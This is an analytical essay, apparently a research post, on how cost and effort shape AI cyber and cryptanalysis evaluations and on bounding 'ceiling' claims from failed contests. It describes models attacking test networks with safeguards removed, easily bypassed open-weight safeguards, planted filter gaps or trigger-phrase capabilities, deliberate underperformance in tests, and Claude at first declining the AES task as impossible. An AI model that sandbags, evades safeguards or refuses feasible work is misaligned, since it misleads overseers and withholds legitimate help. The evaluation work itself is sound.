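AISI's hardest hacking test is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it has no deliberately planted way in. A model starts on a machine connected to the network, without a login for the company's Windows systems, and has to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while an older one never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of runs and their costs:

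| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | no success | no success |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, at 95% confidence. Even at that rate, a success would cost about $215 on average, if the mean cost of a run is close to the median.

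The test conditions made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that a Windows feature for protecting stored credentials was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

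On the other hand, AISI thinks that a better harness, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. The $168 is therefore a reasonable upper bound on the cost to break this network as AISI configured it, for someone who already has a suitable harness and the model without its safeguards. It isn't an estimate of what breaking into a defended company would cost.

### An attack on HAWK for $100,000

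HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at an estimated cost of $100,000.

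The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, it cuts the expected work needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK.

The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several copies of the model worked together, and one rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to make it work.

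At $50 an hour, $100,000 would pay for 2,000 hours of human work. This can't be compared directly with the two years of review, because the reviewers may have spent many thousands of hours on HAWK in that time or surprisingly few. The $100,000 is also the cost of a search that succeeded, so an estimate of the usual cost of such a discovery would have to include the cost of searches that found nothing.

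Anthropic's second result, which also cost about $100,000, shows how a test can fail for reasons other than its budget. Another researcher asked Claude to improve the best known attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. At first Claude wouldn't work on the problem because it considered progress impossible. After the researcher replied that models tend to assume this and need a lot of prompting, Claude rewrote its own harness to search for new ideas.

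Over the next three days the researcher sent only three more substantive messages, mostly telling Claude to keep looking for something hard. Claude eventually found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it was still far too slow to use. If the researcher had stopped after the first runs, the search would have been recorded as a failure even though Claude had hardly tried.

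### Success plotted against the budget

Evaluators can also vary the budget and plot the success rate against it. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues did this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) for models released between April 2025 and April 2026, with five attempts at each task. They counted a curve as levelling off if its slope over the last doubling of the budget was less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

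| Test | Token limit per attempt | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 71 capture-the-flag challenges | 50 million | 10 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network | 100 million | 3 of 5 |
| TerminalBench, tasks on a computer's command line | 10 million | 6 of 6 |
| HealthBench, difficult medical questions | 10 million | 0 of 6 |

On the capture-the-flag challenges, every model was still improving when the test stopped. An evaluator could report what share of the challenges a model solved with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, but could not claim that this was the most it could solve. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of the five models levelled off. The oldest was too weak to get much further, and the newest had completed most of the 32 steps by then.

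Raising the token limit is cheap for a single run. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. About 8% of the tasks were solvable only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. The cost comes from repeating runs. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 challenges would cost $3,550 per model.

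On TerminalBench, raising the budget by 37%, from about 7.3 million tokens (the top of the usual range) to 10 million, improved scores by 1.3 percentage points. Larger increases could add much more. If scores kept rising at the same rate for each proportional increase in budget, a tenfold increase would add about nine points.

How much extra spending seems to matter also depends on the units, as it did for the best score in a contest. The effect looks much larger as a change in time horizon than as a few points on a success rate. AISI defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the horizon of the best models at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A twentyfold increase in the budget multiplied the horizon by about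 seven, which implies an elasticity of about 0.65.

The 14-hour figure needs some caution, because AISI had earlier said the longest task in its set was 12 hours. Two of the newest models at the time, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all of the longest tasks with 2.5 million tokens. As in Palisade's easier contest, the scores were so close to the maximum that extra spending could raise them only slightly.

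A newer model can improve performance more than a larger token budget can. In an earlier study of The Last Ones and a simulated industrial control system, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A ceiling measured on one model is therefore weak evidence of its successor's ceiling, even if the evaluator recorded the spending carefully.

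Even a flat curve doesn't establish a ceiling, because the model might score higher if the same number of tokens were used differently. McFadyen and colleagues compared using the whole token budget on one long attempt with dividing it among ten shorter ones, and counted a task as solved if any attempt solved it. On HealthBench, where longer attempts barely helped, dividing the budget raised the average success rate from 50% to 78%. It helped much less on software and mathematics tasks, and three of the newest models did worse on the mathematics tasks.

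Curves like these can also give a direct estimate of the cost to break. AISI recommends calculating the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure usually falls at first as the budget grows, because very short attempts almost never work, and then rises as more money goes into attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget. That budget is sensible for estimating what an attack would typically cost, but it is probably too low for a ceiling claim, which depends on the rare tasks that a model solves only at great expense.

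### BountyBench

The tests described so far measure what a search costs but not what its results would earn. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measured both. It tested agents on 40 real flaws for which companies had paid bounties of between $10 and $30,485, found in 25 pieces of open-source software. Agents had up to three attempts at each task: finding a flaw without being told what it was, exploiting a flaw they had been told about, and patching that flaw.

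The scores below are from 2025 and say little about current models. Zhang and colleagues published the total bounty value of the flaws that most of these agents patched, from which the last column follows:

| Agent | Found | Exploited | Patched | Average bounty per patched flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% | $393 |
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5% | 32.5% | 90% | $401 |
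| Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% | $396 |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% | 60% | $470 |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0% | 55% | 50% | $221 |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40% | 45% | $213 |

The two agents that patched the fewest flaws also patched flaws with smaller awards, which suggests that flaws with larger awards were harder. None of the six agents could have earned the $30,485 award, because it is more than any of them earned in total for finding and patching flaws.

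However, a few flaws with large bounties could account for most of this pattern. The agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet patched only four more flaws than the one with GPT-4.1, but the bounties for its patches totaled $6,865 more. Codex CLI with o4-mini patched 12 more flaws than the Claude 3.7 agent, but its total was only $3,137 higher. Those extra flaws were apparently hard for the Claude 3.7 agent but did not carry especially high bounties. Companies set bounties mainly by how much harm a flaw could do, and a serious flaw can be simple to fix. For example, one flaw let any user of an AI development platform delete another user's project, and adding a single condition to one line of code fixed it.

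Newer tests on real systems show large gains since then, and again suggest that people's labels are a rough guide to what AI finds difficult. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests the security risks of AI models, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges using real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
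| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. These differences may be due to chance. But an organiser who sets prizes by human judgments of difficulty could easily offer a large prize for a task an agent can do cheaply, or a small one for a task it can't do.

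### What a prize buys when agents do the searching

When agents do the searching, a prize mostly pays for computation, so a modest sum can buy many attempts. At $50 an hour, $7,500 pays for 150 hours of human work. The same amount would pay for 44 runs at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy, or 750 runs at the $10 average for AISI's smaller hacking tasks.

How much a larger prize helps then depends on where the task lies on the curve of success against budget. For Zero Energy, a few hundred dollars would cover a run by GPT-6.2 Astra, and more money could not improve on 12 successes out of 12. The prize matters much more for a task like the HAWK attack. Someone who puts their chance of success at 10% would need a prize of $1 million to justify spending $100,000, but only $1,680 to justify spending $168. A $25,000 prize would be ample for the $168 search and nearly useless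 for the $100,000 one, although an agent did most of the work in both.

Money also can't buy access to an unreleased model. Claude Mythos Preview was still unreleased when Anthropic published the HAWK attack, as *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) notes, so most cryptographers could not have repeated the search at any price. Entrants in a public contest may also have to spend more on getting past a model's safeguards than on the attack itself.

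This restriction may not last long. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found models whose weights anyone can download trail the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability. The open models are also much cheaper to run, and their safeguards are easy to bypass. AISI cautions that this finding doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability. If they do, a prize that nobody could win in January for lack of access might be easy to win by the autumn, with no change in the amount offered.

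Good ideas about where to look may be scarcer than attempts. In BountyBench, telling five agents the general type of flaw to look for, such as a missing permission check, raised the total value of what they found from $5,855 to $10,275. The messages that got Claude to take the AES problem seriously cost almost nothing to write. A prize might be most useful for attracting people who would think of such hints.

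Checking the results can take longer than finding them. Claude developed the AES attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because the researchers could run it from start to finish. Bug bounty reviewers have had the same problem with AI-written reports. An organiser who spends the whole budget on prizes could therefore fail to recognise a real discovery.

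### What a budgeted test misses

A budgeted test usually measures one team's approach, and more money may only pay for more runs of it. Suppose a given approach has a 10% chance of being workable, and each run of a workable approach has a 10% chance of success. One team that makes 100 runs has about a 10% chance of succeeding, because that many runs will almost certainly succeed if the approach is workable. With the same total number of runs, ten teams with independent approaches have a 49% chance, and a hundred teams have a 63% chance.

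Models left to themselves tend to repeat their answers. McFadyen and colleagues stopped an attempt when the model gave three or more similar answers in a row. When the model wasn't told whether its answers were right, this rule ended at least 92% of attempts on four of the five non-cyber tests, long before they had used most of their tokens. Some of those attempts had already produced the right answer, but in the others a larger budget would have made no difference.

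A better harness can still help more than extra attempts, as it did in the 2024 buffer-overflow tests. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos finished the consultancy's test of breaking into a live network, until a cheap harness closed the gap between it and the other models. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) gives another example, in which the settings let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings.

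An evaluator can get some variety without a contest by using several models. When AISI used AI models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, different models had different strengths and seemed to suit different approaches. But the same staff chose the tools and wrote the instructions, whereas each team in a contest makes those choices for itself.

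## How to correct a ceiling claim for effort

When a contest or budgeted test finds nothing dangerous, an evaluator can use that result to put an upper limit on the chance that a particular attacker would succeed, but can't rule out success by every attacker. To calculate the limit, the evaluator needs to know how much skilled work went into the search and how much work the attacker could do.

### What a failed search rules out

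Suppose testers work for T hours without success, and their chance of success in each hour is a small constant, r. The probability of no success in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. If r were above 3/T, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so 3/T is a 95% upper limit on r.

Anthropic says participants in its first jailbreak programme spent over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The upper limit on the success rate is therefore 3/3,000 per hour, or one success per 1,000 hours. At that rate, an attacker who works for 1,000 hours has a 63% chance of success (1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.63), so the true chance could be up to 63%. If an hour of work costs $50, the cost to break is at least $50,000.

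If the testers worked for T hours and an attacker works for A hours, the upper limit on the attacker's chance of success is 1 − 0.05^(A/T), so only the ratio of A to T matters. An attacker who does a tenth as much work as the testers could have up to a 26% chance. One who does as much work as the testers could have up to a 95% chance, so the failed search is very weak evidence that they would fail.

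The formula also gives the amount of failed testing needed to bring the limit down to a chosen level:

| Highest acceptable chance of success | Failed testing hours per attacker hour | Total for an attacker with 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 4,300 |
| 10% | 28 | 28,000 |
| 5% | 58 | 58,000 |
| 1% | 298 | 298,000 |

These limits are worst cases, not forecasts. An evaluator who started out thinking every success rate equally plausible would forecast A/(A + T), or 25%, for the attacker with 1,000 hours. One who already thought the system probably lacked the ability would give a lower figure.

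### When hours differ in value

The calculation assumes a constant success rate, independence between hours, and equal skill in every hour. The assumption about skill is probably the most important. If only a tenth of the 3,000 hours were skilled and the rest had no chance of success, the upper limit would be one success per 100 skilled hours. An attacker with 1,000 skilled hours could then have a chance of success above 99.99%, and one with 100 skilled hours could have a chance of up to 63%.

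The success rate may also change over time. In Gray Swan's later contest, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, which supports a constant rate for attacks that often work. But on HackerOne, the rate of finds declined in proportion to t^(−0.4). If success per hour fell in the same way, the first third of the search would account for about half of the expected successes. The limit for an attacker starting from scratch with 1,000 hours would then rise from 63% to 79%. For an attacker who spent those hours continuing from where the testers stopped, it would be 43%.

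In other searches, the early hours may be the least productive. Suppose nobody can succeed in their first 30 hours because they are still learning the system. A contest in which 150 people work 20 hours each has no chance of success, whereas 30 people working 100 hours each put in 2,100 useful hours. Both contests would report 3,000 hours. Organisers should therefore publish how the hours were spread across participants as well as the total.

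Failed attempts are not independent when entrants try the same ideas. Suppose 20 teams fail, but they tried only five different approaches, each of which either works or doesn't. If the attacker's approach is as likely to work as any of those five, its chance of working could still be as high as 45% (the 95% upper confidence limit). With 20 different approaches, the limit would be 14%. Spending more hours on the same five approaches would not lower the 45% limit.

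### Allowing for a larger prize

An evaluator can use an elasticity to estimate how much more effort a larger prize would have attracted. With a constant elasticity e, multiplying the prize by k multiplies effort by k^e. The table applies this to a tenfold prize and a search of 3,000 hours:

| Source of the elasticity | Elasticity | Effort multiplied by | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per question in the Nairobi experiment | 0.07 | 1.2 | 3,500 |
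| All finds, at Google and on HackerOne | about 0.2 | 1.6 | 4,750 |
| High-merit finds at Google, as published | 1.34 | 22 | 66,000 |
| High-merit finds at Google, refitted as a power | about 1.2 | 16 | 48,000 |

The refitted figure suits this formula better than the published one, but both are very uncertain. Under the confidence interval that Wang and colleagues give for high-merit finds, a tenfold increase in the prize would multiply effort by anything from 2.3 to about 245,000. That increase is also well beyond those they studied.

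The bug bounty elasticities measure bugs found, not hours worked. If bugs get harder to find as people search, hours must have risen by more than the number of bugs found. If higher rewards attracted more skilled people, hours may have risen by less. The number of bugs found may be the more useful measure for a ceiling claim, since a contest that attracts more skilled people is more likely to succeed even if total hours stay the same.

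Elasticities of effort with respect to pay may not apply to a search that could be hopeless. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in which higher pay was effective if workers believed that more effort would improve their results. Someone looking for a dangerous capability that may not exist has less reason to believe this.

The choice of elasticity can reverse the conclusion. If we again assume that every success rate was equally plausible at the start, the chance that a contest with k times the prize would find what the smaller one missed is 1 − k^(−e), where e is the elasticity. For a tenfold prize, that chance is 37% with an elasticity of 0.2 and 95% with 1.34. An evaluator should report both results and be wary of any ceiling claim that holds only at the lower elasticity.

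A low elasticity also makes prizes an expensive way to buy more testing. Limiting the 1,000-hour attacker to a 5% chance requires about 19 times the original 3,000 hours. A prize nine times as large would be enough if the elasticity were 1.34, but it would have to be nearly three million times as large if the elasticity were 0.2. Hiring people for the missing 55,000 hours at $50 an hour would cost about $2.8 million, if enough skilled people were available.

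### Planting tasks with known solutions

Organisers can test how thorough a search was by planting weaknesses they already know about. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the finalists together found 54 of 63 planted flaws, so they had about a 14% chance of missing a real flaw of similar difficulty. If an evaluator thought a particular flaw of this kind was 50% likely to exist, and a search this thorough didn't find it, that estimate should fall to about 13%. If entrants had found only six of ten planted flaws, it should fall to 29%. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many hours the entrants worked.

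The planted tasks have to be as hard as the behaviour the evaluator is worried about, and trying them on a separate group first would be a better check of this than people's difficulty ratings. Using only a few tasks also makes the estimate imprecise. Finding six out of ten, for example, is compatible with a true detection rate between 26% and 88%.

Planted flaws can also attract more searching, according to the model of bug bounties in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024). People in the model may hesitate to search because they don't know whether a real flaw exists. A planted flaw certainly exists, so they have a more dependable chance of being paid.

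In one of their examples, converted to dollars, an organiser with a $5,000 budget invites two people to search for a flaw, and each person's search costs could be anything up to $10,000. There is a 50% chance that a real flaw exists, and each searcher has a 50% chance of finding it if it does. If the whole budget is offered as a prize for the real flaw, people search only if it costs them less than about $1,200. Moving about $1,600 to a prize for a planted flaw that every searcher will find raises this cut-off to $2,200. The chance that someone finds the real flaw, if there is one, rises from 12% to 21%.

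Gersbach and colleagues prove that one planted flaw is enough for this purpose, and that an easy one gives the strongest incentive for the money. But finding an easy flaw shows little about how deeply someone searched. In the model, anyone who searches has a chance of finding every flaw, whereas a real entrant could collect the easy prize and leave. To measure effort as well as encourage it, an organiser should therefore plant tasks of several difficulties. Gersbach and colleagues also suggest using planted flaws as milestones, to count active participants and see how far each has got.

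They add that planted flaws could help sort reports. They cite research that found fewer than a quarter of submissions on major bug bounty platforms were valid, so reviewers could start with reports from people who had also found a planted flaw.

If nobody finds a planted flaw, the organiser must be able to prove that it existed. Gersbach and colleagues propose publishing a cryptographic commitment at the start, which hides the details of the flaw but prevents the organiser from changing them later. For an AI system, the planted weakness could be a deliberate gap in its filters, or an ability that a copy of the model has been trained to show only after a particular phrase. Either would need to be in a test version, because attackers could also exploit a planted gap in a public product.

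### Varying the reward and recording the work

Organisers can measure the elasticity in their own contest by raising the reward in steps. If entrants log 400 hours one week at $10,000 and 500 hours the next at $20,000, the elasticity is about 0.3. At that elasticity, a tenfold increase in the prize would roughly double the hours. This estimate is biased if entrants used their best ideas in the first week or held back because they expected the reward to rise.

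Randomising the reward avoids both problems, but a study of small differences in prizes would need many participants. Suppose the elasticity of hours is 0.2 and the standard deviation of individual hours is 1.5 times the average. An organiser would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of doubling the prize. With a tenfold difference in prizes, about 100 in each group would be enough, but people may object if a stranger can earn ten times as much for the same find. The organiser could instead offer everyone the same terms and randomly choose which forbidden questions or test systems carry the higher reward. The measured effect would then include people switching targets, as some bug hunters probably did at Google.

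Organisers can estimate the hours participants worked by combining usage logs with participants' reports of work done away from the system. They should also record computing costs and the number of attempts, because an AI agent can search for days while its owner does something else.

Educational testing has a related problem, because pupils who don't try score below their ability. Computer-based tests record how long each answer takes, and researchers can treat an answer as a guess if the pupil could not have read the question in that time. Suppose a pupil rushes ten of 40 questions and gets two of them right, along with 21 of the other 30. Leaving out the rushed answers raises the score from 58% to 70%, but this overstates the pupil's ability if they rushed the questions they found hardest.

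A contest organiser could similarly exclude people who spent only a few minutes. This would make the total of hours more accurate but would not change the best result. The school adjustment works because the pupil's other answers are evidence of what they can do. A contest in which nobody found anything provides no such evidence unless the organiser planted some tasks. Excluding people who gave up early also can't show what they would have found if they had continued.

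### Choosing the attacker

The evaluator also needs an estimate of the attacker's effort. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing attackers by six attributes. Three are technical skill with AI, knowledge of the dangerous subject, and access to equipment and other infrastructure. The others are easier to put into numbers:

| Tier | Money | Time | People |
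|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under $1,000 | under a day | 1 to 4 |
| 2 | $1,000 to $50,000 | a day to a week | 4 to 12 |
| 3 | $50,000 to $1 million | a week to a month | 12 to 30 |
| 4 | $1 million to $10 million | 1 to 6 months | 30 to 100 |
| 5 | over $10 million | over 6 months | 100 or more |

An attacker can be in different tiers for different attributes. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone for one to six months with less than $1,000. Another is a group of five criminals who have at least $50,000 but plan to work for no more than a week.

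Zhang based the money tiers on what past attackers spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. Evidence for the top tier is sparse. The time tiers combine how long terrorists planned with how long hackers stayed inside networks before being detected. The tiers are a reasonable starting point, but they are not precise enough to justify treating an attacker who has six months very differently from one who has seven.

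Assuming that everyone works 40 hours a week and is as skilled as the testers, an evaluator can turn such profiles into limits:

| Attacker | Hours | Highest chance of success after 3,000 failed hours | Failed hours needed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people for a week | 200 | 18% | 12,000 |
| One person for about six months | 1,000 | 63% | 58,000 |
| Thirty people for a month | 4,800 | 99% | 280,000 |
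| A hundred people for about six months | 100,000 | over 99.9% | 5.8 million |

A contest of a few thousand hours can therefore provide useful evidence about a small group in a hurry, but almost none about a large organisation. Even the first row could be misleading if the attackers rely on AI agents. GPT-6.2 Astra needed $168 to break into AISI's test network, and a criminal group with $1 million could pay for nearly 6,000 runs at that price. If a contest's entrants had spent only $50,000 on computing, their failure would provide very little evidence about that group. The evaluator should calculate the limit for both hours and computing costs, and use the higher one.

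Zhang also recommends adjusting the test to what the attacker already knows. Testers who stand in for a trained microbiologist should have similar training, or receive answers to the steps that the attacker could complete alone. They also need time to learn the test environment beforehand, or the hours they spend learning it will count as effort without measuring much.

### What companies and regulators ask for

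OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* aims to measure "the full extent of model capabilities" before deployment. According to Zhang's survey of company policies, the framework tries "to approximate the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". If a model deliberately underperformed in tests, OpenAI would look for an elicitation method that overcomes this, or use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit EU and Californian law, but said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation.

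Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025 names "low to medium resourced actors" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and mentions "well-resourced state actors" in connection with cyber attacks. Neither phrase specifies a budget that a tester could match.

Microsoft's framework comes closest to asking for this kind of correction, stating that resources used for elicitation "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors". The AI company Magic's policy describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. If success depended only on computing, at a constant rate, it would take about $58 million of testing without a success to bound that attacker's chance of success at 5%.

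*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on how well they justified their elicitation methods. OpenAI received 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft received 75% each, and five companies received zero because they showed no awareness that elicitation should match threat actors. The scores measure written commitments rather than practice. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for tracking outside changes, such as falling elicitation costs. These changes can make an old ceiling claim wrong even if the model stays the same.

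In the EU, companies can use a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says risk assessment should consider foreseeable system architecture, other software the model may be built into, and the computing resources available when it runs. A test with a weak harness and a small token budget would fit poorly with this principle. The European Commission adds that developers of the most capable models must consider the models' use as agents. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based its outline for company frameworks partly on the Code. The outline calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and "appropriate safety margins".

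California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promises only "appropriate" elicitation, it would be hard to show that it broke its promise, so such a law works better when the framework states an attacker profile and a budget.

Results from different companies are also hard to compare. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, attributes this partly to a lack of standard elicitation methods. It adds that company thresholds generally don't address how highly skilled, well-resourced hackers might use AI. A failed contest provides the least evidence about these attackers.

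*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* advises developers to publish capability as a lower bound, along with the test conditions. In support, it cites research in which one model's pass rate on 89 tasks ranged from about 20% to 80% across publicly ranked harnesses. The paper holds developers who keep control of a model to a higher standard, because they can monitor what people elicit from it after release. Developers who publish a model's weights lose that control, so the paper recommends that they run elicitation tests beforehand. It also acknowledges that not knowing what outsiders will elicit is the best argument for restricting access to a model.

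A lower bound doesn't settle whether a model is safe to release, which was AI Lab Watch's complaint about OpenAI's framework. Publishing an upper limit for a specified attacker alongside it would help with that decision, provided the assumptions are stated. Sometimes the evidence supports no useful upper limit. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, one of its upcoming models.

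### Objections to the correction

No finite amount of testing can rule out a new technique, and the statistical limit covers only attackers who search in roughly the same ways as the testers. An evaluator can add a separate allowance for new methods, and should give the claim an expiry date. If there is a 10% chance that someone develops a decisive technique within a year, the evaluator can't put the attacker's chance of success over that year below about 10%, however many hours the testers worked. Once the statistical limit is well below this allowance, it makes more sense to pay for new approaches than for more of the same testing.

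**The margins are arbitrary.** Lowering the acceptable chance of success from 10% to 5% doubles the testing required, and there is no statistical reason to prefer either number. The choice should depend on how bad the harm would be. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, so there is no published standard to apply. A developer who sets no margin and treats 3,000 failed hours as proof of safety is still implicitly accepting whatever chance remains. Zhang suggests fixing the attacker profile before the evaluation, as medical researchers do with their analysis plans. Fixing the margin then too would stop a developer from choosing one that its results happen to meet.

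**Large prizes may draw people into harmful skills.** *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) uses a model by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang in which honest and criminal hackers race to find the same severe software bugs. The model suggests that a higher bounty instead makes the honest hackers more likely to win. However, it fixes the number of hackers of each kind, so it can't show whether prizes create new attackers. It also assumes that the company repairs each bug after discovery, which isn't possible for an AI model whose weights are already public.

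Higher rewards at Google didn't noticeably increase the number of newcomers, which is mildly reassuring, but they did attract a few highly productive ones. A person who learns to get weapons instructions out of a model keeps that skill after the contest. For biological and chemical risks, it is probably better to use vetted participants and harmless substitute tasks, even though vetting excludes some people who might have succeeded. The organiser should then say that the ceiling claim is based on a restricted group.

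### A model wording

For an invented contest on a simulated 20-step cyber attack, a corrected claim could read:

> The system tested on September 1, 2026 completed 12 of the 20 steps, so it can do at least that much. Nobody got it to complete all 20. Entrants logged 3,000 hours and spent $50,000 on computing, and the top reward was $25,000. They could use any harness but could not retrain the model. They found six of our ten planted weaknesses. People who had solved our hardest planted task worked 1,200 of the 3,000 hours. Counting only their hours, and assuming a constant success rate, we cannot rule out a chance of success as high as 39% for five equally skilled attackers working for a week, or 92% for one working full-time for six months. These limits do not apply to attackers who can spend much more on computing, retrain the model or use a method that our entrants did not try. We do not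 know how many more skilled people a larger prize would have attracted. This claim expires on March 1, 2027, or as soon as someone demonstrates a substantially better harness.
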